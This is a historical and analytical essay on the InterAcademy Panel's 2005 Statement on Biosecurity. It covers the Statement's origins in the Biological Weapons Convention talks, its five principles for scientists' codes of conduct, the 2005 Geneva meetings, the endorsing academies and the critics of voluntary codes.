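# The InterAcademy Panel's 2005 Statement on Biosecurity and Its Principles for Scientists' Codes of Conduct

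## Why science academies were asked for principles, 2001 to mid-2005

The IAP Statement on Biosecurity is a two-page text on how scientists should guard against the misuse of biology. The InterAcademy Panel on International Issues (IAP), a worldwide network of science academies, released it on 1 December 2005. It sets out five principles (awareness, safety and security, education and information, accountability, and oversight) for anyone writing a code of conduct for life scientists. The Statement is not a code and is not binding. Governments had spent that year discussing such codes under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), and the Statement came out four days before their closing meeting.

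Biosecurity here means protection against the deliberate misuse of biological materials and knowledge, while biosafety means protecting people and the environment from accidental exposure to dangerous organisms. The National Academies' *The 2nd International Forum on Biosecurity*, a report from the main scientific advisers to the US government, lists French, German, Russian and Chinese as languages that either lack the word "biosecurity" or use the same word for both, which is awkward for a text addressed to academies everywhere. The underlying concern is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge, materials or methods can serve beneficial and harmful ends.

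### The treaty and the failed protocol

The BWC forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological and toxin weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covers their use in war. The BWC came into force in 1975 and had 155 member countries, called States Parties, by June 2005. It has no verification system, so states largely have to rely on one another's assurances. Chemical weapons, by contrast, have a treaty organisation with the resources to police them. The BWC's arrangement looked inadequate in 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run a huge secret weapons programme in violation of the treaty. Evidence of Iraq's efforts was emerging at about the same time.

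The proposed remedy was a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty with measures for checking compliance. The Ad Hoc Group negotiated over it for seven years. According to Guillemin's *Can Scientific Codes of Conduct Deter Bioweapons?*, the United States withdrew from the talks in July 2001 and in December pressed the other governments to disband the group. The treaty's five-yearly review conference, then in session, broke off and did not resume until November 2002.

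When the States Parties came back, they agreed on a modest programme. Each year from 2003 to 2005 they would hold a two-week Meeting of Experts and later a one-week Meeting of States Parties, on topics fixed in advance, to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action". The topic for 2005 was "the content, promulgation, and adoption of codes of conduct for scientists". John Freeman, the British ambassador who chaired the 2005 meetings, described the programme in the Harvard Sussex Program's *CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2005) as a "fall back option" from which most people had expected little, though he thought it had turned out useful. Freeman (2005), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Meeting of Experts*, told British parliamentarians that the States Parties neither aimed nor expected to devise or adopt a code of conduct that year.

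So codes replaced the protocol on the agenda, and several governments resented the change. At the June 2005 meeting, Iran, Cuba, Algeria and Libya called again for a binding instrument in their opening statements. Canada supported codes but said they could not replace Article IV of the treaty, which obliges each state to take whatever measures it needs to prohibit and prevent biological weapons at home.

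The idea was much older. *New Scientist* ran an editorial headed "Wanted – A Code of Conduct" in 1968, and in 1985 the American Society for Microbiology published a code of ethics asking its members to discourage uses of microbiology "contrary to the welfare of humankind", without explaining what those were. Governments took up the idea only after the protocol failed. *Towards a Life Sciences Code* (Rappert 2004) collects what they asked for. In November 2001 President Bush proposed a code of ethical conduct for bioscientists "that would have universal recognition". A British government paper of April 2002 proposed that academic and professional bodies set international standards for work relevant to the treaty. That September a UN working group on terrorism recommended codes that would keep weapons scientists out of terrorist activity and restrict public access to their expertise. The three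 requests were rather different, and the restriction in the last is hard to reconcile with scientists' reliance on publishing.

### What a code was supposed to do

Rappert, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, complained that despite the enthusiasm for codes, their functions remained "ill defined". He divided them into three types, a classification that is still in use. A *code of ethics* is aspirational and alerts people to ideals. A *code of conduct*, in the strict sense, is educational or advisory. It gives guidelines, raises awareness and prompts debate. A *code of practice* is enforceable. It requires or forbids particular acts and relies on professional or legal rules to be effective. Diplomats tended to call all three "codes of conduct", which made it easy to agree that codes were desirable.

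Slides by Rappert and Dando, in *Challenges in Proposing a Code of Conduct with Dual-Use Perspectives*, list several problems a code might solve. Scientists may not know about the treaty or about dual use, and someone may pressure them to join an illicit weapons programme. The line between the individual's responsibility and the profession's may be unclear. International agreements do not address individuals, and existing rules on biosafety and biosecurity may need supplementing.

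The best-documented difficulty was ignorance of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The National Academies judged that very few working life scientists would have reason to know the treaty or their responsibilities under it, since it had ended the open weapons programmes that might have taught them, and their training did not cover it. But telling scientists about the treaty would do little to change the minds of those who had already heard the argument and rejected it. Rappert and Dando, who had run workshops with more than 600 members of British university biology departments, describe a "classic open science" type who believes that the threat is hype, that advanced research adds almost nothing to it, and that security review of projects or papers would do harm.

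The BWC was designed to bind governments, so a scientist has duties under it only where national law creates them. Guillemin notes that many countries had still not passed such laws. A code could address scientists directly, and Freeman's later summary of the discussions, the United Nations' *Synthesis of Considerations, Lessons, Perspectives, Recommendations, Conclusions and Proposals* (2005), lists this among the benefits. A statement of ideals seems a weak protection for scientists under pressure to build weapons. They would need someone to report to and some safeguard against reprisal.

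Governments and scientists were also waiting for each other to act first. According to Rappert and Dando, governments expected scientists to lead on the conduct of research, while scientists expected governments to lead on security, and neither had dealt with the area it was leaving to the other. No single body obviously spoke for biology. The National Academies' *Recognizing the Importance of Education*, a 2010 appendix, notes that the International Council for Science (ICSU) had about a dozen member unions in the life sciences but only one each for physics and chemistry. A network of national academies was one of the few bodies that could plausibly speak for scientists in general, and according to the Arms Control Association, many States Parties looked to it for a first step.

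### The academies take it up

The IAP, founded in 1993, exists to help academies advise the public and governments on world problems. It usually issues short statements that member academies endorse, such as those on population growth in 1994 and human reproductive cloning in 2003.

Sources differ on when the IAP's Biosecurity Working Group was created and who its members were. The IAP dates the General Assembly's decision to create the group to 2003, while the National Academies' *Life Sciences and Related Fields* (2011) says the executive council established it in 2004. Both may be right, if the assembly made the decision in 2003 and the council set up the group the next year. Koos van der Bruggen (2009), in *Science of Mass Destruction*, also gives 2004 and lists six members, the Dutch, British, American, Chinese, Cuban and Nigerian academies. Guillemin adds Italy. The shorter list is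 probably correct, because the National Academies' history gives the same six, with the Netherlands as chair until 2009, and the American academy was itself a member. Italy hosted the group's first big conference, which may be why Guillemin includes it.

Accounts also differ on who prompted the IAP to act. Guillemin, who thinks voluntary measures are a poor substitute for law, says that the US State Department and the States Parties encouraged it. Van der Bruggen traces the group to American scientists, and in particular to the work that produced *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The US National Research Council released that report in October 2003, and it is known as the "Fink report" after Gerald Fink, the MIT biologist who chaired the committee. The two accounts are compatible, because an administration that had refused a binding protocol had good reason to welcome scientists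 who were already proposing to govern themselves.

The Fink report was being planned before the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, but those events drew attention to it. Its central claim was that biologists have "an affirmative moral duty to avoid contributing" to biological warfare or bioterrorism. Since nobody is obliged to do the impossible, the committee did not ask scientists to guarantee that their results would never help an attacker, but it said they can and should take "reasonable steps" to avoid contributing. It left the research community and its organisations to define what was reasonable. The IAP's text would take roughly the same approach, stating a firm general duty and leaving the detail to people closer to the laboratory.

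The committee also recommended international meetings, so that other countries' oversight would harmonise with whatever the United States developed. Rappert traces the First International Forum on Biosecurity to that recommendation. The IAP, ICSU, the InterAcademy Medical Panel (a sister network for medicine) and the US National Academies held the forum in Como, Italy, from 20 to 22 March 2005. Just over fifty people from 20 countries discussed codes of conduct, "sensitive" information and publication policy, and the oversight of research. The forum's rules barred formal conclusions and recommendations. The organisers circulated a summary of the ideas among themselves but published no final report, so there is little public record of the only lengthy discussion of codes that the academies are known to have held before Geneva.

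### From a code to principles

Rappert and Dando record that the IAP agreed in early 2004 to produce a code, and van der Bruggen confirms that its first idea was a code for its member academies. He writes, without giving a reason for the change, that the IAP "eventually" chose a statement of five guiding principles that the members could "translate" into codes of their own.

Rappert and Dando come closest to explaining why the academies were asked for principles rather than a single code. They say in one line that academies differ in their timeframes, rationales, remits and composition, and conclude that national academies would engage with codes in different ways. This is plausible. The Chinese Academy of Sciences runs research institutes and employs their staff, so it could impose a rule that the Royal Society, a fellowship with no authority over laboratories, could only recommend. A set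 of principles allows for such differences, which a single code does not.

Habit may have played a part, since the IAP was used to producing endorsed statements. Broad principles also fit at the top of the "matrix" Rappert had proposed in September 2004, in which aspirational, educational and enforceable codes would each do a separate job. How much either consideration influenced the Working Group is guesswork.

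One member of the group had published doubts about this kind of text. On 9 June 2005, days before the experts met, the Royal Society (2005) warned in *The roles of codes of conduct in preventing the misuse of scientific research* that it is extremely difficult to list principles for all scientific work "without producing bland and generic statements". It saw clear benefits in more detailed codes for a particular field and audience. In a companion paper, *Issues for discussion at the 2005 Meeting of Experts* (2005), the Society suggested building such a code onto health and safety law, which already required British researchers to assess the risks of new work, though few knew the law in detail. It said that a code researchers consulted before starting a project and again at key stages would be more useful than "a code that is a reference document".

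Yet the Royal Society helped to draft the Statement and then endorsed it, as Anthea Lipsett reported in *Times Higher Education* that December. This only partly contradicts the Society's warning, which concerned principles for the whole of science, whereas the Statement covers the biosciences and presents its principles as material for codes still to be written. But the Society had seen the value in specific, everyday codes, which the IAP left others to write.

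### Geneva, June 2005

Freeman wanted scientists to attend, and on 24 March, two days after the Como forum closed, he wrote to the States Parties with a preliminary list of 17 organisations to invite, including the IAP. He eventually wrote to about 50 organisations, and about 30 accepted. When the Meeting of Experts opened on 13 June, 82 States Parties attended, together with eight intergovernmental bodies, 16 non-governmental organisations and, as "guests of the Meeting", 23 scientific, professional, academic and industry bodies. More than 500 people took part. Guests were new to a disarmament forum, and at Iran's insistence the official report recorded that their presence set no precedent.

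Graham Pearson, who covered the meeting for the Harvard Sussex Program, found the sorting of experts haphazard. Some attended as guests and others as members of government delegations. Some who had done original work on codes attended only as representatives of non-governmental organisations, so the official list of suggestions could not include their points. The US National Academies, which produced the Fink report, were in this last group, while the IAP and the Royal Society were guests.

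Governments disagreed about whether to have an international code, the question that mattered most to the IAP. Malaysia and Nigeria wanted one. The United States, whose president had asked for a universally recognized code less than four years earlier, now said that a universal code was "not, in our view, feasible". Cuba agreed, arguing that poor countries could not carry out a model that rich ones had adopted. Shared principles with separate national codes were about the most that all of them could accept. By the end, Pearson saw some recognition of the value of a matrix of codes, with an overarching set of moral and ethical principles above the more detailed texts. The IAP seems to have had its principles with it already, so it probably did not give up its own code in response to these speeches.

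The only evidence for that is one sentence in the National Academies' history, which says that the IAP introduced the Statement in Geneva "in draft form" during the experts' meeting. The history was written five years later, but by people well placed to know. Pearson's report, written at the time, mentions no draft. Of the suggestions in the paper that Freeman annexed to the meeting's report, it attributes 369 to governments and 59 to guests, including six from the IAP. Neither account names the person who spoke for the IAP.

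Endorsements followed over the summer and autumn. *International Scientists Call To Do No Harm* (2005), a Royal Society of New Zealand press release published by Scoop, says that more than 60 academies had signed up since the June meeting. It does not say whether the wording changed in that time.

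## What the Statement says, principle by principle

The Statement is dated 7 November 2005. The IAP (2005) offers its principles to individual scientists and "local scientific communities" that may want to write a code "for their own use". It says that code writers should take the principles into account and that the list is not comprehensive. The wording is mild, which suits a non-binding text. Most of the demands use the word "should", two principles open with an "obligation" or a "responsibility", and "must" never appears. In *Towards an Aspirational (Ethical) Code under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, Dando, Novossiolova and colleagues (2021) class the Statement as an aspirational code, similar to the Hippocratic Oath. This is the first of Rappert's types, the code of ethics, although the IAP refers only to codes of conduct.

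The Statement opens with a short preamble that describes the benefits of recent science, gives scientists a "special responsibility" for dual use, and slightly misquotes Article I of the BWC. The treaty allows agents and toxins that have a justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", but the IAP's quotation omits "protective". That word covers defensive work such as testing masks and detectors, which tends to be where arguments about the exemption start. The omission was probably a copying error, since none of the five principles depends on the word, but 68 academies endorsed the Statement with the error in it.

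### Awareness

Under the first principle, every scientist has an "obligation to do no harm". Scientists should always consider the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of their own activities, including possible harm, and recognise that a good conscience does not excuse ignoring misuse. They should also refuse research "that has only harmful consequences for humankind".

The duty to think is broad. "Reasonably foreseeable" is a standard from negligence law, based on what a competent person could have anticipated, so a scientist who never considered the matter has no defence. The line about conscience goes further. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, takes it to mean that responsibility does not stop with publication. In *Do no harm, 1* (2024), he holds that if someone else misuses the work, the original authors are "inescapably part of the equation".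 This seems right, and it is the boldest claim in the document, because researchers criticised for risky work often answer that they are not terrorists.

The duty to refuse is much narrower, because it covers research with "only" harmful consequences. Scientists need not refuse a project that has a small benefit and enormous potential for harm. Nearly all dual-use research is exempt too, since by definition it has a beneficial side. Even scientists in a weapons programme could cite the vaccine they were developing for their own troops as a benefit. The principle also has no step between thinking about harm and refusing outright, such as weighing risks against benefits, redesigning the experiment or asking someone for advice.

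Others proposed different limits on research in 2005. The Royal Society thought referees should reject grant applications whose potential risks outweigh their potential benefits, though its example of work to prohibit (a dangerous product and no gain in knowledge) is almost as narrow as the IAP's. Margaret Somerville, an ethicist at McGill University, and the microbiologist Ronald Atlas published a code in *Science* that year, reprinted in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Biosecurity Codes*. It requires scientists to refuse research that is meant to facilitate bioterrorism or has "a high probability" of being used for it, which could rule out a project with real benefits. Few later codes are much stricter than the IAP's on this point. Oeschger and Jenal (2018) compared eight codes and guidance documents, including the Statement, in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*.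 They found that only one, from Germany's Max Planck Society, proposed refraining altogether from lawful research with disproportionate risks.

A narrow duty to refuse has a decent argument behind it, because the benefits of research are hard to foresee. The Royal Society gave the example of a 1982 poxvirus experiment that later led to candidate vaccines for a wide range of infections and cancers. Nobody could have promised that at the time, and a stricter rule might have stopped the experiment. But this doesn't justify leaving out a review, which need not take much work. The Royal Society cites the journals of the American Society for Microbiology, which in 2002 received 13,929 manuscripts, gave 313 of them special screening and sent two to the full publications board.

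Taken literally, doing no harm is a very high bar, because no scientist who publishes can guarantee that the results will never harm anyone. Wain-Hobson calls it "an incredibly low bar", which is true only because the practical demands that follow it are so modest.

### Safety and security

The second principle applies only to scientists who work with "agents such as pathogenic organisms or dangerous toxins". They have a responsibility to use good, safe and secure laboratory procedures, whether these come from law or from common practice.

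This principle is mostly about biosafety. The single word "secure" has to cover locks, inventories, staff vetting and shipment control. The principle does not apply to someone who works only with genetic sequences on a computer.

The standard is whatever the law or the profession already expects. British laboratories already had to assess risks by law, and those holding listed organisms had to notify the police. The wording sets no minimum for a laboratory in a country with weak laws and poor habits, where the principle would be most useful. Some copies have a footnote that supplies a minimum by citing the World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, "Second Edition (Revised)". That edition is an odd choice, because the WHO had published a third in 2004 with a chapter on laboratory biosecurity, and the Royal Society was already citing the 2004 manual in June as a possible set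 of minimum requirements.

### Education and information

Under the third principle, scientists should know, spread information about, and teach the national and international laws, policies and principles that aim to prevent the misuse of biological research. The principle does not distinguish between scientists who have students and those who do not.

Of the five principles, this one responds most directly to the ignorance of the BWC that many people had complained about. It is also easy to satisfy on paper, with one slide in an induction lecture. It covers the teaching of rules, and a student could memorise the treaty and still not notice a dual-use problem in her own research. In its other June paper, the Royal Society had made the harder request that degree programmes use past cases to teach students to identify possible misuse of science.

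### Accountability

Under the principle titled "Accountability", scientists who "become aware of activities that violate" the BWC or international customary law should raise their concerns with "appropriate people, authorities and agencies". This is a narrow duty to report, and it does not require anyone to account for anything, despite the title.

The duty to report has a high threshold. Strictly speaking, only a state can violate the BWC, so a lone extremist with a home laboratory would not count, though the drafters presumably meant any activity of the kind the treaty prohibits. But the treaty prohibits activities according to their purpose. The same bacterial culture is lawful in a vaccine plant and unlawful in a weapons plant, and a junior researcher usually sees the culture without being told the purpose. Someone who merely suspects a violation has arguably not "become aware" of one.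 Careless storage, breaches of national safety rules, and reckless but lawful experiments fall outside the duty. Somerville and Atlas set a lower threshold, "reasonable grounds to believe" that an activity is likely to contribute to bioterrorism or biowarfare, and allowed scientists to go to the public.

The IAP also names no body to report to and offers no protection to the person who reports. In June, the Royal Society had suggested that a British scientist could go to the local safety committee or the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator. For international cases it suggested the International Union of Microbiological Societies, ICSU or the Red Cross, and it thought a nominated person might need to handle queries in confidence. A text for more than sixty countries could hardly name a British regulator, but it could have listed the international bodies or asked every code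 to name a contact. The omission is most serious for a scientist in a state weapons programme, because the appropriate authority may be running the programme.

Scientists did not readily accept a duty to report, which may be why the drafters kept it limited. Oeschger and Jenal list the obligation to report suspected misuse among the more contested items in the codes they compared.

### Oversight

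The last principle applies to scientists who oversee research or who evaluate projects or publications, including laboratory heads, grant referees, journal reviewers and editors. They should "promote adherence" to the principles among the people they supervise or evaluate, and "act as role models". Wain-Hobson admires how this principle draws in administrators, watchdogs and journal editors "in one fell swoop".

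The oversight principle applies widely but requires little. Promoting adherence means encouraging it, which a referee can do without ever turning anything down. Because the duty is to promote "these principles", the referee's only ground for refusal is the one in the first principle, that the research has only harmful consequences. The duty falls on scientists, so universities, funding bodies and publishers have none of their own, and the principle does not call for a committee or a review procedure.

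### The chairman's synthesis

Nine days after the date on the Statement, the United Nations issued Freeman's synthesis of the suggestions from the June meeting. It collects what delegations and guests had proposed, repeating the phrase "it was suggested that". Because no government had agreed to any of these suggestions, the synthesis could be much more specific than the Statement.

| Principle | What the IAP asks of scientists | What speakers in Geneva suggested for codes |
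|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Consider foreseeable consequences; refuse research with only harmful ones | Check data at every stage for unexpected implications; give criteria for unacceptable risk; name areas of high-risk work |
| Safety and security | Use good, safe and secure procedures | Cover storage, transfer and export too; require training and, where applicable, licences |
| Education and information | Know and teach laws, policies and principles | Put codes into courses and textbooks; use case studies |
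| Accountability | Raise concerns about violations of the BWC or customary law | Report abuse and worrying unexpected results; name a contact point; protect the person reporting and the rights of those reported; set sanctions |
| Oversight | Promote the principles; act as role models | Apply codes to funders, publishers, managers and technicians; give guidance on publishing results |

The areas of high-risk work included making microorganisms more virulent or more resistant to drugs, and synthesising pathogens. But another suggestion in the same paper was that codes should consider the intent and potential of research "rather than attempting to define permissible or forbidden experiments". Freeman did not have to reconcile the two suggestions, but the IAP had to produce one coherent text, and it named no experiments.

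The Statement and the synthesis share some wording. The synthesis calls for scientists to investigate the "reasonably foreseeable" consequences of proposed work, and it mentions raising concerns. The Royal Society took part in both processes and had used "reasonably foreseeable consequences" in both of its June papers, so it may be a common source. But lawyers have long used the phrase, and there is no evidence of who took it from whom.

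The comparison is imperfect because Freeman's list was for codes and the IAP was writing principles. Freeman recorded a suggestion for three layers of codes, much like Rappert's matrix. Under that plan, a contact point belongs in the bottom layer, the rules of particular institutions. The IAP therefore didn't need to name the contact itself, but it could have added a sentence telling code writers to name one, which would have been valid in any country.

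### A hypothetical case

Suppose a university group is developing a vaccine for livestock. The project is lawful and its risk assessment is in order. A postdoctoral researcher then gets an unexpected result that would help someone who wanted to cause disease.

The awareness principle required little of her before the experiment, because the result was not reasonably foreseeable. Now that the result is known, the consequences of continuing and of publishing are foreseeable, and she should bear them in mind even though her intentions are good. She need not stop, since a vaccine project plainly has benefits, but she should go on handling the material safely and securely, and she should know what the BWC prohibits. The accountability principle does not require her to tell anyone, because its duty to raise concerns applies to violations of the treaty and nobody has violated it. However, the synthesis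 suggests that codes should require scientists to notify others when unexpected results may have security implications, as hers may.

The head of the laboratory is also subject to the oversight principle. He should encourage the researcher to think about misuse and should set an example, perhaps by raising the matter at a group meeting. The Statement leaves him to decide whether to inform the safety committee or the funder, whether to repeat the experiment, and who may see the data. If a stranger at another institute asks for a sample, the Statement's only guidance is the word "secure".

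When the group submits a paper, the reviewer is evaluating a publication, so the oversight principle applies to her too, and she can reasonably ask whether the authors have considered misuse. If they have, and want to publish everything, the Statement gives her no basis for asking them to cut a method or for advising the editor against publication. The Royal Society was clearer. It thought that referees and editors should consider dual use, and that changes before publication might be necessary in very rare cases and rejection in even rarer ones.

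Nobody had a full answer for how to handle an unexpected result. When Freeman asked, the Royal Society pointed to journals' guidelines and proposed an international scientific panel that could advise governments. The IAP expected codes to fill the gaps, but a university committee writing its code from the five principles alone would not learn that this gap existed.

### Dates and copies

The Statement is dated 7 November 2005 but was released on 1 December. *scientists must help prevent misuse of science and technology* (2005), a 16 December entry on the art and politics site context weblog, gives the release date. The New Zealand academy's press release of 2 December uses the words "today published", perhaps because of the time difference. Later writers sometimes treat 7 November as the date of issue, as in *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic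 pathogens*.

Copies of the Statement differ slightly. The one on the Science Council of Japan's website, which looks like the IAP's original two-page layout, has the footnote to the WHO manual and opens with a line from Rabelais, "Knowledge without conscience is simply the ruin of the soul". This epigraph fits a little awkwardly with the first principle, according to which conscience is not enough. The weblog copy has the epigraph but not the footnote. The IAP's current PDF has neither, nor does the copy in the Union of the German Academies of Sciences and Humanities' *IAP-Statement on Biosecurity* (2005), a press release of 21 December. On the IAP's web page, a stray "2" still follows the words "common practice", where the footnote used to be.

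A variant that may matter more appears in the reprint that van der Bruggen appended to his 2009 chapter, where the fifth principle ends at "supervision or evaluation", with no clause about role models. The English is also slightly rougher throughout, with "the obligation to do no harm" for "an obligation" and "disseminate and teach the national and international law". Dando and colleagues print the same five principles without the clause, and present their text as the annex to the Government of the Netherlands' *Development of a Code of Conduct on Biosecurity* (2008), a paper on the Dutch code. So both reprints have a Dutch connection, and the Dutch academy chaired the Working Group. The most likely explanation is that a late draft survived in the academy's files, and that someone polished the English and added the clause about role models before November. Nobody has confirmed this, but if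 it is right, these reprints are the only visible trace of how the wording changed.

### The endorsers

The list in the IAP's PDF has 68 names, though a quick count gives 67 because the Macedonian and Malaysian academies share a line. Two of the 68 are not national academies: the African Academy of Sciences and TWAS, the academy of sciences for the developing world. An impressive range of academies endorsed the Statement, including those of the United States, Cuba, Russia and China, of India and Pakistan, and of Israel and Palestine.

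The IAP's web page and several press releases give the number of endorsers as "over 60", sometimes alongside 68. Van der Bruggen gives 69, perhaps because he counted one academy that asked to join later. According to the IAP, the academies of Chile and Uzbekistan, the Pontifical Academy of Sciences and the Caribbean Academy of Sciences all asked to join after the release. The IAP mentions them above its list of endorsers but has not added them to it. The safest figure for 2005 is 68 endorsers, 66 of them national bodies. The IAP had 94 members by January 2008, so roughly a quarter had not endorsed the Statement.

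Endorsement committed an academy to very little. The IAP wrote above the list only that the academies "have endorsed" the principles, with no promise to write a code, publicise the text or report on progress. The Australian Academy of Science's *Endorsement—Biosecurity* (2005) is a single paragraph that summarises the Statement and links to no plan. Scoop recorded that New Zealand's academy called the Statement "entirely consistent" with its members' existing code, which suggests that the academy saw nothing to change. The German academies used the headline "International scientists pledge to do no harm", although no individual scientist had made a pledge.

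## How governments, critics and academies responded, December 2005 to 2009

The Meeting of States Parties opened in Geneva on 5 December 2005, four days after the IAP released the Statement. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 87 States Parties attended, along with seven countries that had signed the treaty but not ratified it, two observer states, four international organisations and 18 non-governmental organisations. The IAP, which had been a guest of the meeting in June, attended as one of the non-governmental organisations.

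John Freeman, who was still chairing, told the opening session that the IAP had formally agreed the Statement, that it was relevant to the week's work, and that delegations would receive it. Graham Pearson again covered the meeting for the Harvard Sussex Program. He summarized about thirty opening statements, and only his summary of the American one mentions the IAP Statement. The US delegation welcomed the principles and said that 69 of the IAP's 92 members had endorsed them, one more than on the IAP's own list. Pearson's summaries are short, so other delegations may have mentioned the Statement in passing.

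Sims (2006), in *Towards the BWC Review Conference*, observed that only the United States kept strictly to the topic of codes of conduct, while most governments used their time to discuss the future of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Malaysia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, said that a legally binding agreement was the only sustainable way to strengthen the treaty. Among the governments that discussed codes, Nigeria thought a universal code could be mandatory, Switzerland wanted states to report periodically on how they were carrying one out, and Russia gave priority to national criminal law.

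Sergio Pastrana of the Cuban Academy of Sciences spoke about the IAP's work at a lunchtime seminar that the Royal Society and the US National Academies hosted on the Wednesday. The IAP was not among the organisations that addressed the delegates on the Monday afternoon.

### How the chairman's text shrank

That Wednesday afternoon, Freeman circulated a draft agreement of six prose paragraphs, based on his synthesis of the June suggestions. It did not win consensus, so on Thursday he tried a list in the format of the previous year's report. On Friday the States Parties adopted a shorter version of the list.

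Freeman's opening paragraph had said that codes could help to combat bioterrorism as well as biological weapons, raise awareness of "the potential risks inherent in scientific activity", and help scientists to fulfil their ethical obligations. Delegations removed bioterrorism and the phrase about risks, although a later item says that science could be misused in ways the treaty prohibits. They changed the ethical obligations to "ethical principles", described codes as "voluntarily adopted", and added that the primary responsibility for carrying out the treaty rests with states. They also deleted five items on how to publicise codes, leaving only a line about "continuous efforts" through "appropriate channels".

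The remaining text mostly described a good code, which should be compatible with national law, simple, useful for making decisions, broad in scope and regularly reviewed. It should not place undue constraints on research or on international exchange for peaceful purposes. It should cover managers and technical staff as well as scientists, though the synthesis had also included funders and publishers. The only requirement for people that the States Parties agreed on was to understand the purpose and "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of their activities and the need to abide by the treaty. The agreed paragraphs contain no duty to refuse harmful research or to report violations. The academies, though cautious, had asked more of scientists on both points.

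The Arms Control Association's *States Agree to Pursue Bio Codes of Conduct* adds that the final report dropped language specifically encouraging governments to implement codes actively. Richard Lennane, the meeting's spokesperson, told the association's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, that many States Parties, particularly developing countries, had argued for "less detail in a consensus document". China publicly argued for national codes. On the day Freeman's first draft appeared, its head of delegation, Hu Xiaodi, told the Xinhua news agency that codes should reflect countries' "different levels of economic and scientific development and different management systems".

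This is a good argument against detailed international rules, since a licence requirement means little in a country with no licensing agency, but it is a weaker argument against shared principles. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had just endorsed the same five principles as dozens of other academies, and a Chinese university later helped write the Tianjin Guidelines, an international set of principles for codes of conduct.

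Iran objected on procedural grounds, arguing that the mandate was to "promote" a common understanding and that reaching one would involve negotiation, which was not the purpose of the meetings. Sims put more of the blame on the United States, which in 2002 had insisted on narrow topics and on keeping each year's work separate. He still thought the chairmen's preparatory work could have supported a more substantial text, even with negotiation banned. Pearson thought governments were most at ease with a format they had used before. All of this probably contributed. Under consensus, a delegation that disliked a sentence could hold up the whole text, and few governments cared enough about codes to fight for one.

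According to the Arms Control Association, an annex to the final report "included several of the principles outlined in the IAP statement". The best available check on this is Pearson's account of the final report (BWC/MSP/2005/3 in UNODA's list), which reprints the substantive paragraphs and describes the two annexes. One annex is a list of documents and the other is Freeman's synthesis. In the United Nations text, the synthesis overlaps with the Statement but does not mention it or the IAP. Freeman first sent the synthesis to governments on 20 September, seven weeks before the date on the Statement, so any influence must have come from the IAP's contributions in June. The States Parties recorded that this annex "was not discussed or agreed upon and consequently has no status", so its inclusion in the report does not show that governments had adopted the IAP's principles.

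Press coverage was modest and mainly in specialist outlets such as *Times Higher Education* and *Arms Control Today*. UN Geneva's official press release, *States Parties to Biological Weapons Convention Conclude Meeting* (2005), summarises the agreement on codes but does not name the Statement.

### The case against codes

Rappert and Dando summed up the standard complaint that the provisions of professional codes are "banal, open to interpretation, internally conflicting". They also asked what a code would say about matters that divide governments, such as how open a country should be about its biodefence work, or whether it may develop agents that incapacitate people without killing them. The Statement does not address either question.

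The IAP could reply that it was writing for people who draft codes, and that a more specific text would have lost signatures. Rappert's *Pacing Science and Technology with Codes of Conduct* (2011) supports the second point. A UN official had asked the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology, which trains scientists from developing countries, to produce a code, and the centre sought the IAP as a partner. The IAP chose to write principles instead, in large part because it could not get all its member academies to adopt a single code, and the partnership ended. The centre then settled for "building blocks" that others could use.

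One international body after another offered advice on codes but left others to write them, a habit Rappert calls "deferral". He accepts that leaving the details to people closer to the laboratory can be prudent, but he saw little sign that those people had taken up the job.

Another difficulty was that many biologists saw no problem for a code to solve. Dando and Rappert had met this view in their workshops. Their *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* (2005) describes 25 seminars they ran, all but one in Britain. They presented real cases, starting with an experiment that had unexpectedly made the mousepox virus more dangerous. They asked whether the researchers should have done the work and whether they should have published it, then challenged the answers.

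Participants often responded that limits were futile, because somebody would do the experiment eventually and everyone in the field would hear about it. The organisers had hoped to find the point at which participants began to worry. They expected little concern about the artificial synthesis of poliovirus, so they prepared an extreme case, the effort to recreate the 1918 influenza virus. Participants considered this irrelevant too, and the organisers dropped the slide. Some participants also said that publication was fairly safe because others would struggle to repeat an experiment from the article, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the spread of knowledge cannot be stopped.

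These seminars were designed to provoke discussion, so they are a poor measure of how many biologists held each view. But Dando and Rappert found that participants had given dual use little prior thought. This supports the usual defense of codes, which was that they were meant to raise awareness. If the objections were first reactions, a code that prompted discussion in a department might change some minds. It would be less likely to persuade a biologist who had considered the question and still thought controls were pointless.

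Guillemin objected to using codes in place of law, citing the history of weapons programmes. Tens of thousands of microbiologists worked in secret state programmes in the twentieth century. By her account, very few recanted and none risked blowing the whistle. They worked in closed communities, sheltered from criticism, and saw themselves as patriots or dedicated government employees. Appeals to individual conscience are unlikely to achieve much in such communities. Guillemin wanted stronger legal restraints, and noted that no treaty made it a crime for an individual to help develop biological weapons.

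The States Parties had agreed that codes should work "in conjunction with other measures including national legislation". Guillemin thought codes could be an important step in raising awareness. She also defended the IAP's education principle, arguing that political work by scientists is crucial, though the principle looks unrealistic because they get almost no professional reward for such work. She objected instead to American policy, because the government promoting codes had abandoned the protocol. The IAP could not have met that objection by improving its wording.

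Codes also do little about people who intend harm. Van der Bruggen quoted a remark from a 2007 conference of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, that a code can "make good people better" but probably has a negligible effect on deliberate malice. He agreed that a code could not make abuse impossible, but noted that Dutch research had classed the use of biological weapons as a "low likelihood, high impact risk". For such a risk, he argued, a code may be more effective than strict measures that hamper research. His argument rests mainly on the burden that strict measures place on research, so it gives a government a reason to try a code first but does not show that the code would reduce the risk.

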